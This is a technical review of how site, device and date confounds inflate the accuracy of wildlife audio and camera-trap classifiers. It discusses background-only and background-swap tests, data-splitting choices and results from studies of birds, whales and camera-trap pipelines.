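# Recording-site and equipment confounds in ecological audio and camera-trap models

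## How a wildlife recording reveals its place, device and date

Ecologists monitor much of the world's wildlife with unattended devices. A camera trap stays at a fixed spot and takes pictures when heat or motion triggers it. An autonomous recorder, used for animals that are easier to hear than to see, runs on batteries, switches on at programmed hours and stores the sound until someone collects it days or weeks later. Work with these recorders is called passive acoustic monitoring, and under water it uses microphones called hydrophones. Both kinds of device produce more material than people can go through. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, noted that the time experts need to sort pictures by hand severely limits the size of camera-trap studies.

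A species classifier, a model that names the animal in a picture or short sound clip, takes over the sorting. Researchers train it on examples labelled by experts, adjusting the model's internal numbers step by step so that its answers match the labels more often. Training favours any feature that helps predict the label. In pictures of deer, antlers help, but so does a fallen tree in the background if that tree appears mostly in pictures of deer.

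Models that identify species in wildlife recordings have become good, but their performance varies by site. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a general model that can name more than 800,000 species, on pictures from 546 camera traps, and supplied the list of species expected at each one. The model scored above 90% at 161 of the cameras and between 50% and 80% at another 162. Accuracy often falls at new camera locations, a problem that *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) still lists as persistent. The cause is hard to identify because a recording contains much besides the animal.

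### How a place comes to predict an animal

A site is the fixed place where a camera or recorder stands. Animals live in particular places, so each site has its own mix of species. Beery and colleagues chose twenty cameras from one region, the American Southwest, to keep the wildlife consistent, but each location still had its own distribution of animals. Underwater recording sites can also differ greatly in how often ships are nearby. In *When Big Data Becomes a Curse*, Spadon, Renaud and Aravindan (2026) labelled 908,072 underwater recordings by whether radio position reports placed a ship within 50 kilometres. The share with a ship nearby ranged from 0.49% at one deployment (one station in one season) to 99.8% at another. At either end of that range, knowing the deployment is almost enough to predict a recording's label.

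A fixed camera records the same background in every frame. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of datasets for testing models on unfamiliar data, includes 203,029 pictures from 323 camera traps, 8,494 of them from one location. A model that trains on the same slope and bushes thousands of times can learn to recognise them, which helps it predict the species because certain animals frequent that slope. Each sound recorder likewise picks up its own site's mixture of water, insects, wind and traffic.

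The microphone also affects the recording. Its frequency response, the curve showing how strongly it picks up each pitch relative to the others, is seldom flat. *Lost in Translation*, which covers acoustic research on bats, lists 13 microphone models across the studies it examined, with large differences in sensitivity between frequency ranges. Potenza, Zaffaroni-Caorsi and colleagues (2024) write in *Biases in Ecoacoustics Analysis* that recorders of different brands mostly produce files with different properties from the same surroundings, and that two units of the same model can also differ.

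The evidence on that last point is mixed. Lapp, Stahlman and Kitzes (2023), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of the Performance of the Low-Cost AudioMoth*, played the same noise to five new AudioMoth recorders. The units differed by at most about 4 decibels at any frequency, and some of that may have come from the measurement. How the recorders were housed and mounted mattered more. A sealed, weatherproof vacuum bag reduced sensitivity by 5 to 10 decibels above 10 kilohertz, and a recorder on a tree trunk 30 centimetres thick was about 25 decibels more sensitive to high sounds from the front than from behind. So two identical recorders can still record the same sound differently if one is on a thin stake and the other is on a trunk.

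A team with few devices and few days covers one site and then the next, so site, device and date change together. Of the 18 stations that Spadon and colleagues could follow through both seasons of their data, 17 had one hydrophone model in the first season and another in the second, so any difference between the hydrophones is also a difference between the seasons. As Jeon and colleagues stress, vegetation, weather and the species present also change over the months at a single camera, so a picture can reveal roughly when it was taken as well as where.

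Researchers can measure how much of this a model picks up by having it identify the site instead of the animal. Williams, Balvanera and colleagues (2025) did this in *Unlocking the soundscape of coral reefs with artificial intelligence*, using one-minute recordings from reefs in three regions. Their best models named the correct site 89% of the time in Indonesia, compared with 25% by chance, and 56% of the time in Australia, compared with 8% by chance. In French Polynesia they were almost always right. The team had rotated its recorders among the sites in Indonesia and Australia but could not do so in French Polynesia because of the depth of some sites, and they think this lack of rotation is probably why the sites there were so distinct. The Indonesian and Australian results are better evidence of how much a recording reveals about place, since rotation had at least weakened the link between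 site and device.

### Confounds, spurious cues and ways to split the data

A confound is a property of the recording, such as site or date, that correlates with the label in the data but is not what the label means. *Automatic acoustic identification of individuals in multiple species* (Stowell, Petrusková and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two birds, only one of which has a territory near a river. A model can tell them apart by the sound of the river. Recording each bird against several backgrounds would break this correlation, but that is hard to do when a bird keeps to its territory.

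A spurious cue is a confound that a trained model uses to make decisions. A confound can also be present in the data without affecting a given model. Spadon and colleagues found that five simple measures of a recording's sound could predict, well above chance, which model of hydrophone had made it. They used the same five measures to detect ships, but declined to conclude that the ship detector relied on the hydrophone.

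A recording condition is the combination of site, device and surroundings in which someone made a set of recordings. A single term is useful because the three so often change together. Papers often call this combination a domain. According to *Mosquito acoustic identification at unseen recording sites* (2026), a monitoring programme meets a new recording condition whenever it equips another site, changes microphones or moves its insects from cages to cups.

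Whether a test can expose a spurious cue depends on how researchers split their data into training and test sets. A random split divides the data item by item, so both sets contain the same sites, devices and days. A grouped split keeps all the data from a given site, device, day or source in the same set. *A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections* (2026) compares a random 80/20 split of very short sound frames, "as in common practice", with a split by whole recordings. Under the random split, neighbouring frames from one recording can end up in different sets.

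Suppose that site A has 90 pictures of deer and 10 of foxes, while site B has 10 of deer and 90 of foxes. A rule based only on the site labels every picture from A "deer" and every picture from B "fox". In a random split, the test pictures come from the same two sites in about the same proportions, so the rule scores about 90%. The rule doesn't cover a new site C, which has equal numbers of deer and foxes. If C's background looks more like A's and every picture there is therefore labelled "deer", the score falls to 50%, the same as guessing at random.

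If C had 90 deer and 10 foxes, always answering "deer" would again score 90% and look like good classification. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the accuracies on each class, so that rare classes count as much as common ones. Here the rule gets all of the deer and none of the foxes, which averages to 50%.

Another common measure is AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive item above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance level. Suppose the site rule gives every picture from A a deer score of 0.9 and every picture from B a deer score of 0.1. In a random split, a random deer outranks a random fox 81% of the time (deer from A, fox from B) and ties with it 18% of the time. Ties count half, so the AUC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. At site C, every picture gets the same score, so every deer ties with every fox and the AUC is 0.5.

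Real gaps can be much smaller than this. Spadon and colleagues' ship detector had an AUC of 0.661 under a random split and 0.612 at stations absent from training. The difference of 0.049 has a 95% interval from 0.040 to 0.056, so the random split clearly inflated the detector's score, though this doesn't show what the detector was using.

### What a fall in accuracy leaves open

In the deer and fox example the cause of the fall is obvious, because anyone can read the rule. With a trained network there is usually just a pair of scores, and accuracy can fall at a new site for at least four reasons:

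- the model relied on the old background;
- the new site has a different mix of species;
- the animals look or sound different there;
- the recordings are harder.

The mix of species can change a model's accuracy substantially, even when the background has no effect. A model that responds only to the animal and recognises 98% of deer and 70% of foxes at every site would score about 95% on 90 deer and 10 foxes, but about 73% on 10 deer and 90 foxes. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each species, is 84% at both sites, so it corrects for this difference. It helps less when the sites have different species, because the average then covers different classes. Koh and colleagues note that their class-averaged score can vary between test sets for this reason.

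Nor are the animals of one species the same everywhere. Many birds have regional dialects, and Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Dialect Bird Species Recognition with Dialect-Calibrated Augmentation*, studied ten North American species across three regions. A small network that they trained in one region was right 97% of the time there and about 60% and 59% of the time in the other two. Balanced accuracy fell as well, from 96% to 47% and 53%, so the proportions of species can hardly explain the whole loss. The authors put it down to dialect. That is plausible, but another of their results fits a different cause at least as well. When they changed the network's normalisation to a kind that suppresses differences between recording devices, accuracy in the other two regions rose to 75% and 69%, though it dropped to 90% at home. This is what one would expect if part of the difference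 between regions lay in the equipment and not in the birds. (The change may also have evened out some real differences in song, so it doesn't settle the matter.)

Some sites are also harder than others. Beery and colleagues list six problems that make camera-trap pictures difficult even for people: poor light, motion blur, small or distant animals, bushes in the way, camouflage, and animals so close that only part of the body shows. A site with more of these problems will lower any model's score, even if the model has never learned a background. Koh and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the test data fixed where possible. This means comparing a model trained elsewhere with one whose training included recordings from the new site, and testing both on that site's recordings.

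Frean and Marsland (2026), in *Mitigating Domain Shift in Bird Call Recognition*, compared two sets of New Zealand bird clips, one from a national monitoring programme and the other from six sites in the Waitākere ranges near Auckland. They matched the proportions of species and the amount of data, trained the same network on each set and tested it on both. A clip counted as correct only if the network got every species in it right.

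| Training clips | Score on national clips | Score on Waitākere clips |
|---|---|---|
| National | 57.8% | 21.7% |
| Waitākere | 30.7% | 35.1% |

In the top row, the network trained on the national data scored 36 points lower on the Waitākere clips than on the national ones. That drop overstates the effect of the move, because a network with Waitākere training reached only 35.1% on the same Waitākere clips, 13 points above the national network. The bottom row understates the effect. The Waitākere network fell only from 35.1% to 30.7% when it moved to the national clips, but the national network scored 57.8% on those clips.

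This design matches the species and controls for the difficulty of the test, but the two sources still differ in equipment, geography and recording practice, and Frean and Marsland state that they cannot attribute the loss to any one of these. They also had no record of which national clips came from the same session, so clips from one session may have ended up in both the training and test sets, which would have inflated the 57.8%.

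Accounts of camera-trap models often claim more than a comparison of accuracy at familiar and new locations can show. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) attributes the lower accuracy at new locations largely to the repeated background, and *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) includes the claim that models "tend to learn the cameras as much as the animals". Koh and colleagues, who measured such a fall themselves, wrote more cautiously that overfitting to particular species at particular locations "may account for" it. To test this explanation, researchers need to alter the cue itself. They can remove the animal and check whether the model still finds the answer, as a model can when it identifies a bird from background sound alone. They can also keep the animal, change the background and see whether the answer changes.

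## Individual birds identified by the sound of their territories

Research on individual birds has produced the most direct tests of both kinds. Stowell and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which bird of a species was singing, then ran both kinds of test on it. Biologists want such classifiers to work because they usually follow individual birds by catching and marking them, which disturbs the birds and can bias the results.

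### Three species and one set of equipment

The study covered little owls, tree pipits and chiffchaffs. A male little owl's territorial call is a single syllable, which probably stays the same for years. A male tree pipit has about 11 syllable types, which he combines into varying songs, and his repertoire is stable too. A male chiffchaff has 9 to 24 syllable types and may replace them, so his repertoire can differ almost completely from one year to the next.

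A territorial male sings from the same patch of ground for much of the season, so recordings of him also capture the background sound of that patch. A nearby river would be an obvious cue to his identity, but Stowell and colleagues expected most cues to be subtler, such as the relative loudness of particular sources or their distance from the microphone. A person might not notice these, but a classifier could still rely heavily on them.

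Equipment can explain little of what the classifier learned. The team recorded all three species with one model of microphone, the Sennheiser ME67, and one of two Marantz recorders, the PMD660 or PMD661. They carried the microphone to each bird, so there was no separate device for each territory. Distance is harder to rule out. The recordists stood 5 to 15 metres from the chiffchaffs and up to 50 metres from the owls, depending partly on how much each bird tolerated people. All the recordings of a shy male may therefore have fainter song and relatively louder background sound.

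The chiffchaff results deserve the most weight because that species has the most reliable labels. Every chiffchaff wore coloured leg rings, which confirmed its identity. The team identified pipits by rings or by song structure. Few of the owls had rings, so the team inferred their identity from the location of the territory and the pattern of the call. The owl labels therefore depended partly on place, which makes it hard to interpret a test of whether the classifier uses place.

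The team split each recording into stretches when the bird sang or called and stretches when it was silent. Most studies discard the silent stretches, but all the tests below depend on them.

| Comparison | Birds | Song or call clips (training / test) | Background clips (training / test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiffchaff, same year | 13 | 5,107 / 1,131 | 5,011 / 1,100 |
| Chiffchaff, same year, 15 clips per bird | 13 | 195 / 1,131 | 195 / 1,100 |
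| Chiffchaff, later year | 10 | 324 / 201 | 304 / 197 |
| Little owl, later year | 16 | 545 / 407 | 546 / 409 |
| Tree pipit, same year | 10 | 409 / 303 | 398 / 293 |
| Tree pipit, later year | 10 | 409 / 313 | 398 / 306 |

Test clips always came from different days or years than training clips. This is a grouped split by date.

The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Stowell and colleagues gave it one of two kinds of input. The simpler kind measures the sound's energy in each of 40 frequency bands. The other, which they call learned features, comes from a procedure that uses the training clips, without their labels, to find a more informative way to represent the sound. Both kinds are averaged over the whole clip, including the gaps between notes. The team had filtered out steady noise beforehand, but that doesn't remove the sound of a passing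 car or another bird.

### How the tests work

In a background-only test, researchers run the model on inputs that don't contain the animal. Stowell and colleagues trained their classifier on song as usual, then tested it on stretches of the recordings where the birds were silent. A classifier that had learned only voices would perform at chance, with an AUC of about 0.5. A higher score means that background sound alone helps identify the bird, and that the classifier has learned at least some of this association.

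The background-swap test, which Stowell and colleagues call adversarial data augmentation, keeps the bird and changes the background. They summed a test clip of chiffchaff A, for example, with a background-only clip from chiffchaff B's territory. The answer should still be A, but a classifier that has learned the sound of B's territory may now give B a higher score. They did this once for every test clip, then measured the change in AUC and the change in the scores themselves. The second measure is more sensitive, because a score can change a lot without changing which bird ranks first.

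The test has two weaknesses. Adding B's background to A's clip leaves A's own background in place, so a classifier may pass while still getting some help from A's territory. A classifier may also fail either because the added sound pulls it towards B or because the clip is noisier and harder, and the authors mention both possibilities. A comparison with clips given more of A's own background would separate these two explanations, but the study has no such control.

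The remaining two manipulations change the training data. In stratified data augmentation, the team mixed each training clip with background from every other bird in the set, so that 13 chiffchaffs gave 13 versions of each clip. This weakens the link between song and territory without removing it. Suppose each bird has 100 clips. Before mixing, bird B's background occurs only with B's song. Afterwards it occurs in all 1,300 versions of B's clips and in 1,200 clips of the other birds, one version of each of their originals. A classifier that assigns every clip with B's background to B would now be right 52% of the time, down from 100%. That is still much better than one in 13, but the song is now a far more reliable guide than the background.

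The other change was to add an explicit background class. The classifier trained on the silent stretches as a separate category alongside the named birds, in the hope that it would learn not to associate the background sounds with any particular bird.

### How much the territory contributed

Within a single year, every version of the classifier reached an AUC above 0.85 on the chiffchaffs. With only 15 training clips per bird, the AUC was about 0.70 to 0.80. In a later year it was around 0.60, not far above chance.

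Part of the drop between years could come from the smaller training set, which had about 32 clips per bird instead of nearly 400. But the classifier trained on only 15 clips per bird still did better within the year, so the passage of time must account for much of the difference. By the next season, the surroundings had changed and some males may have moved, but the songs had changed too, and the AUC doesn't separate the effect of the background from that of the songs. Comparisons between old and new sites have the same ambiguity.

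In the background-only test, which used only stretches where the bird was silent, the AUC was close to 0.70 for chiffchaffs, whose training and test recordings were one day apart. For tree pipits, whose recordings were weeks apart, the result was at chance. Stowell and colleagues suggest that the background becomes less closely tied to the bird over time, which is plausible, since weather changes, leaves grow and other species stop singing. But the comparison doesn't isolate time, because the two species lived in different habitats, which the paper acknowledges as an influence, and the chiffchaff classifier had about 12 times as many training clips. A better test would compare the same birds at intervals of a day, a week and a month.

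Swapping reduced AUC less than the chiffchaffs' background score would suggest. Across all three species, its effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). AUC dropped sharply only for the within-year chiffchaff classifier with the simpler features. In the tests on later years, AUC rose very slightly.

The paper infers that, except in the chiffchaff case, the classifier was largely ignoring the background. I would put less weight on that inference for the later years if the added backgrounds also came from those years, as the separate sets of test backgrounds suggest.

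By then, B's territory may have sounded different from how it did in training. If so, adding the newer sound could not mislead even a classifier that had learned the earlier one well.

The scores themselves changed in every case. Stowell and colleagues measured the typical change as the root-mean-square difference between a clip's scores before and after the swap. Learned features and stratified mixing together reduced this difference by a factor of roughly 2 to 6, depending on the species. In their statistical model of the chiffchaff results, mixing reduced it by an estimated 58% or so, and learned features by about 40%. Using both also removed the large drop in AUC in the within-year chiffchaff test.

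Mixing makes the training set many times larger, which can help for reasons unrelated to territories. The preprint of the study, *Automatic acoustic identification of individual animals* (Stowell, Petrusková and colleagues, 2018), has the same dataset sizes and main results but no control for this. The journal version added one for the within-year chiffchaffs, using a training set of the original size with half original clips and half mixed ones. With learned features, the AUC was 0.926, as good as with the full enlarged set. With the simpler features, it was 0.899, slightly worse than with the full set but still better than without mixing. So most of the benefit came from the variety of backgrounds rather than the number of clips.

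The explicit background class helped much less. It did not significantly improve AUC (p = 0.62) and did almost nothing to steady the scores under swapping (p = 0.87). It did let the classifier detect whether any chiffchaff was singing, with an AUC above 0.95, but a classifier can do that and still use the sound of a territory to decide which bird is singing.

The improved system, with learned features and stratified mixing, recognised song much better in most cases, but its score on background alone hardly changed. In the statistical model for all three species, the improvements raised performance on song by 0.85 and lowered performance on background by 0.04. The paper reasonably concludes that the gain came from the birds' voices. But its recommendations also state that above-chance recognition of background "strongly implies confound", and the improved chiffchaff classifier still fails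 by that standard, although swapping no longer lowers its performance.

Without song, a model has only the background to use, and even a faint association with the territory may be enough to beat chance. A high background-only score is therefore good evidence that the data contain a confound and that the model has learned some of it, but it doesn't show how many of the model's correct answers depend on the territory. The swapping test shows how much the association affects the model's answers when the bird is singing.

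### Earlier studies with one session per bird

Stowell and colleagues designed their tests with several studies from 2008 to 2016 in mind. These had reported methods that could recognise a bird whatever it sang, which would be very useful for species with large or changing repertoires. Most had recorded within a few hours of one day, and in the studies by Fox and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues, all the clips of a bird came from a single session. Training and test clips recorded so close together share the same weather, microphone position and background noise.

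The chiffchaff results suggest that this matters a good deal. If the background still held enough information for an AUC of 0.70 after a day, it probably holds more after a few minutes. However, Stowell and colleagues did not rerun the earlier methods, and say only that those results "may have been over-optimistic". Cheng and colleagues had also selected recordings with little noise, which should have limited what a classifier could learn from the surroundings. The birds in those studies may well have been recognisable by voice, but single sessions can't establish how well or for how long.

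Polasik (2025), in *Comparing manual and automated methods for identifying individual great gray owls*, still lists one of Cheng and colleagues' older studies among the successes of automated identification. Knight, Rhinehart and colleagues (2024), in *Individual identification in acoustic recordings*, reviewed 598 studies and found that 96% of them reported individuals to be distinguishable. But as they point out, many studies count identification as a success if it beats chance. Chiffchaffs could be identified better than chance even from recordings of their territories in which no chiffchaff was singing.

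Their review treats background sound mainly as something that masks a voice, and much less as something that could stand in for it. One of its suggestions for collecting more training data is to place recorders in the core areas of territories and label the birds by territory. That would be an efficient way to get labels, but every bird would then have its own site and its own device, and the advantage of Stowell and colleagues' shared equipment would be gone. (Knight and colleagues also call for repeated recordings of the same individuals across seasons and years, which would help.)

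### Tests in recent work on individual identification

*Detection, communication, and individual identification with deep audio embeddings* (Tolkova, Klinck and colleagues, 2026) shows what a background-only test can reveal. The study used 234 calls from 11 North Atlantic right whales, recorded by suction-cup tags on the animals. Each whale's calls came from a single tag in a particular environment. The researchers used BirdNET, a model that identifies bird species, to convert each call into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the sound. A simple classifier then learned to identify the whale from these numbers.

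The classifier identified the right whale for 84% of the calls. The team then repeated the whole procedure with one second of noise from just before each call, and got 79%. Always naming the whale with the most calls would have given about 23%. Unlike in Stowell and colleagues' design, the classifier tested on noise had also trained on noise. The 79% therefore measures how well the noise identifies the whale, not how much a classifier trained on calls would rely on that noise. Even so, the original 84% was clearly very weak evidence of individual voices.

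To clean the recordings, Tolkova and colleagues subtracted the average noise from each call and then set everything below a loudness threshold to zero. After subtraction alone, accuracy on the noise clips was still 65%, so such a cue can be hard to remove. With a strict enough threshold, accuracy on noise fell to 24%, while accuracy on calls stayed at about 66%. The team concludes that the calls do identify the whales.

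They are probably right, but the control is weaker than the two numbers suggest. At that threshold, the example noise clip in the paper is silent, so it can't be used to identify a whale. In a call clip, noise that coincides with the call may be loud enough to exceed the threshold. A tag may also change how the call itself sounds, through its microphone or its position on the body, and testing on noise from before the call can't rule this out. Testing on a second tag deployment of the same whale would address both problems, if such recordings exist.

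Recent bird studies more often leave these tests out. Szipl, Baotic and Kotrschal (2025), in *Variability and individuality in the contact calls of jackdaws (Corvus monedula)*, recorded adult males of one flock with the same equipment in the same meadows, so neither territory nor device can explain their results, but differences between recording sessions could. They held out 30% of the calls for testing and describe neither a split by session nor a background-only test, so calls from one session could be in both the training and test sets. A neural network that used images of the sound identified the right bird for 85.8% of one type of call. A second model reached 76.7% using nine measurements of the call, chosen from a set that mostly covered pitch and timing. The lower figure is better evidence that jackdaws have individual voices, because background noise affects the measured pitch of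 a call less than it affects an image of the entire clip. They attribute the network's advantage to finer detail in the calls, but some of it could also come from differences between sessions, even though they had reduced the noise in each one.

Gallego Londoño (2026), in *Identifying individual birds even when vocalisations run long*, describes a much larger study of 87,865 vocalisations from 352 birds of seven species, including chiffchaffs. It also starts from BirdNET embeddings, and accuracy ranged from 93.9% to 98.3%. Gallego Londoño proposes testing in another population, place or year as a next step, and better understanding the cues behind each prediction. Until those tests are done, these figures should be compared with the within-year chiffchaff results, not with the AUC of 0.60 from a later year.

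Identification errors matter most when biologists use the identifications to count birds. *Automated identification of individual birds by song enables multi-year recapture* presents a method that needs no labelled examples and applies it to ovenbirds, a North American songbird, at 126 locations over four years. It reports 96% accuracy and estimates that 70% of the birds survived and returned from one year to the next. If such a method relied partly on the sound of a location, it would tend to identify a newcomer as the territory's previous owner, and the survival estimate would be too high. An accuracy figure rules this out only if the test includes different birds that held the same territory in different years.

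Current advice is mostly about how to split the data. *Twelve quick tips for applying deep learning to animal sounds* (Ghani, Baier and colleagues, 2026), which Stowell co-wrote, advises against random splits and recommends testing on sites or periods that were absent from training. It does not mention the background-only or swap tests. Holding out sites is good advice for species identification, but it is impossible for a bird that sings in only one territory, because it removes every recording of that bird. The remaining option is to split by date, as researchers also do with photographs of individual animals, but the chiffchaffs' territories were still recognisable after a day.

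## Camera traps tested at new locations

In 2018, Beery and colleagues held out whole sites for testing, which is possible for species that walk past many cameras. Their networks are long out of date, but the experiment is still worth studying because it compared whole pictures with pictures of the animal alone.

### Twenty cameras in the American Southwest

The dataset has 57,868 images from 20 locations. Its 15 classes, not counting empty frames, are single species, such as coyote, or groups, such as birds. The team randomly held out ten locations from training, nine for the final test and one for tuning. At the other ten, images from even days went into training and images from odd days into the test.

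With alternating days, training and test pictures cover the same seasons. When the team used a single cut-off date instead, the vegetation and the animals had changed between the two periods, which made the test harder for reasons unrelated to location. The drawback of alternating days is that a test picture from a known location usually comes from the day after a training day, so the test at known locations is rather easy.

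Beery and colleagues trained a standard image network first on whole images and then on crops, the rectangles online workers drew around each animal. They left out empty images in both cases.

| Input | Error at known locations | Error at new locations | Difference | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% | 22.0 points | 115% |
| Cropped animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.4 points | 140% |

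Cropping cut the error by more than half at both kinds of location. The gap between them halved in percentage points but grew in relative terms, so the halving alone doesn't show that the scenery had caused half of it.

The two measures disagree because cropping enlarges the animal as well as removing scenery. In an uncropped picture, the animal may be a small part of an image that the network shrinks to 299 by 299 pixels. The enlargement probably helps a great deal, because the network did far better on crops even at known locations, where familiar scenery could have helped it.

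The smaller gap isn't in itself evidence that the network had learned backgrounds, because enlargement alone could have produced it. Errors at known locations fell by 57%. If enlargement were the only effect and removed the same share of errors everywhere, errors at new locations would have fallen from 41% to about 17.5%. They fell to 19.6%, so on this assumption removing the scenery brought no extra benefit there. The assumption may well be wrong, since hard pictures needn't improve at the same rate as easy ones.

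Even on cropped images, the network made more than twice as many errors at new locations as at familiar ones, so the scenery outside the crop can't be the whole cause. A crop still preserves some background around the animal, the light, the camera angle and traces of the equipment, as some cameras used infrared and others a white flash. Some of the mistakes look like ordinary difficulty recognizing the animal. In one burst of three frames, the network classified a bobcat as a cat each time, with an average confidence of 0.82. It also classified another bobcat, in an unfamiliar pose, as a raccoon.

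Differences in species mix probably explain little of the gap, since the overall proportions were similar in the two test sets. The network could still have learned to associate particular animals with particular places, but the study has no background-only or background-swap test to check this.

The team also trained detectors, models that draw a box around an animal. Finding animals transferred to new locations better than naming them did. One detector's average precision, which has a maximum of 100, was 77.1 at known locations and 70.2 at new ones. When the team judged each burst by its most confident box, the scores were almost equal, at 84.8 and 84.1. This may be because a detector has to learn what all animals have in common and how they differ from any scenery, while a classifier has to learn small differences between species from whatever pictures it has.

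More training pictures of a species also helped at new locations, but slowly. According to trend lines that Beery and colleagues fitted, a classifier needed about 10,000 training pictures of a species to do as well at new locations as it did at known locations with 500. Individual species scatter widely around those lines, so the factor of 20 is rough.

### Two larger tests

Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues (2020) later found an even larger drop in accuracy. *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps* used 47,279 pictures from 36 locations in the parks of Alberta, Canada. The best of their six networks was right 95.6% of the time at known locations and 68.7% at new ones.

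These two figures come from tests that differ in two ways, and both differences widen the gap. For the known locations, the team split the pictures at random, with 90% for training and 10% for testing. But each time something triggered a camera, it took five frames, one second apart. If all five are in the dataset, the chance that a test frame has none of its four neighbours in training is about one in 10,000. The 95.6% is therefore largely a score on near-copies of training pictures.

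To test the network at new locations, Schneider and colleagues divided the locations into five groups and held out each group in turn. Some species, such as Canada geese, occurred only at particular locations, so in some rounds the network may have been tested on species missing from its training images. No network could identify those species, whether or not it had learned any backgrounds. Schneider and colleagues describe this problem and ran all five rounds because of it, but averaging the rounds doesn't remove it, so the fall of 27 points is a poor measure of the effect of changing location. Their main advice, to routinely report accuracy at many new locations, is still sound.

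iWildCam, the camera-trap part of the WILDS collection, avoids both problems. Koh and colleagues kept every burst in one piece and removed test images of any class that was missing from training. They trained on 243 cameras and tested on 48 others, and also on different days at the training cameras. There are 182 classes, one of them for empty frames.

Their main measure is macro F1. A species' F1 score combines precision (the share of pictures labeled "ocelot" that show an ocelot) with recall (the share of ocelot pictures that the model labels "ocelot"). Macro F1 is the average over all species, so, like balanced accuracy, it counts rare species as much as common ones. It fell from 47.0 out of 100 at known cameras to 31.0 at new ones. Plain accuracy fell much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%. About a third of the pictures are empty and a few species make up much of the rest, so a model can keep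 most of its accuracy while missing many rare animals.

The size of this gap is also uncertain. On a further 32 new cameras set aside for tuning, the network had a macro F1 of 37.4 and an accuracy of 62.7%, one better and the other worse than on the 48 test cameras. Koh and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in the species and in the share of empty frames. They advise holding the test pictures fixed but didn't do so themselves, reasoning that so many randomly assigned cameras should be about equally hard. They ask others to check this. They are probably right that a substantial gap would remain, but the figure of 16 points is imprecise, since two groups of new cameras can differ by 6 points of macro F1.

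They also tried three training methods that use the camera labels to make a network less dependent on the camera.

| Training method | Aim | Macro F1, known cameras | Macro F1, new cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Lowest average error | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| CORAL | Internal features with similar statistics at every camera | 43.5 | 32.8 |
| IRM | Features for which one final classifier is best at every camera | 22.4 | 15.1 |
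| Group DRO | Lowest error at the worst camera | 37.5 | 23.9 |

Only CORAL scored higher than ordinary training at new cameras, by 1.8 points, not much more than the variation between repeated runs. It narrowed the gap between known and new cameras mainly by doing worse at known ones. Koh and colleagues suspect a fault in how IRM estimates its penalty when a camera has few pictures, and half of the cameras had fewer than about 200. Beery and colleagues had already tried a related method, which penalises a network when the location can be predicted from its features, and saw no improvement.

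One possible reason is that these methods penalize differences in feature statistics between cameras, which discourages the network from learning the animals as well as the backgrounds. Each site has its own mix of animals, so features that represent them well should have different statistics at different cameras. The experiments don't test this explanation, though it fits CORAL's worse performance at known cameras.

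### Systems that find the animal first

By 2026, researchers and conservation organisations commonly used two models in sequence to identify animals in camera-trap images. The widely used MegaDetector, trained on millions of images from many projects, finds animals, people and vehicles but does not identify species. A second model then classifies each detected animal from a cropped image. Google's SpeciesNet combines MegaDetector with a classifier that has more than 2,000 labels, and returns a broader group, such as a family, when confidence in the species is low. DeepFaune, maintained by a French-led consortium of more than 50 partners, detects and classifies European animals using its own detector.

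In *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, Alsini (2026) reviewed 201 journal articles on automated camera-trap analysis and found MegaDetector in 52 of them. Researchers tested beyond the training data in some way in 124 of the studies (62%) and held out whole sites or locations in 61. The share of studies with any testing beyond the training data has shown no upward trend since 2020, and testing has changed less than the models. These studies measured losses of six to nearly seventy points. According to Alsini, the exceptions are models trained on pictures from many places, and some of these models have passed checks at hundreds of unfamiliar stations.

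*Standing on Open Shoulders* cites a large 2024 comparison by Gadot and colleagues in which classifying crops instead of whole images improved macro F1 by around 25%. This average doesn't show whether the gain was greater at new locations, as one would expect if cropping helped mainly by removing a misleading background.

Alsini is more confident about the cause and attributes much of the loss at new sites to models having learned the scenery. The review's most striking example is a system whose accuracy rose from 57% to 95% when it was given the animal cut out of the frame. This result is open to the same doubt as the 2018 crops if the cut-out also enlarged the animal. Better evidence comes from studies in the review that trained models on animals pasted onto varied backgrounds, much as Stowell and colleagues mixed birdsong with sound from other territories. The models then gave more weight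 to the animal and less to its surroundings, so they had been using the surroundings before. This change doesn't show how much accuracy they had lost at new locations by relying on the surroundings.

In *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, Paul Fergus of Liverpool John Moores University tested four models on 31,131 images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, none of which had contributed training data to the regional models. A two-stage system, MegaDetector followed by a classifier for 33 African taxa, named the species correctly in 90.1% of images. Two single-stage models, which find and name animals in one step and were trained on the same regional data, did so in 55.6% and 54.7%.

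This comparison controls only for the regional training data, although Fergus writes that it isolates the design of the models from their training data. The two-stage system also used MegaDetector, which was trained on images from many other projects, and its classifier started from a network that had learned general visual features from a very large image collection. The single-stage models found no animal in about a quarter of the images, compared with 1.6% for the two-stage system. When they did find one, they named it correctly 72% of the time, compared with about 92% for the two-stage system. Broad training therefore seems to have helped the two-stage system both find and name animals, and these results can't show how much cropping contributed.

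SpeciesNet scored 53.0%, mostly because it named a species in only 57% of images. Of those names, 93.6% were right. In another 31.7% of images its answer was correct but too broad to count, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo.

Testing on held-out sites may not be enough to predict how well a model will do in a new project. Fergus split the regional training archive by site, and the African classifier had a macro F1 of 0.991 (out of 1) on crops from the held-out sites. The full system scored 0.902 in the three new countries. That score includes the detector's mistakes, but the detector missed few animals. A new site in a familiar project therefore seems easier than a new project, perhaps because sites within a project share cameras, habitats or ways of labelling.

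The British study, *Standing on Open Shoulders*, is more useful for examining whether a supposedly new location really is new. Fergus adapted DeepFaune to 28 British classes, using an archive built up over a decade of projects. The test images came from MammalWeb, a separate citizen-science collection, but a comparison of digital fingerprints showed that 1,039 of the 21,640 candidate test images were exact copies of images in the archive, including 954 that matched training images.

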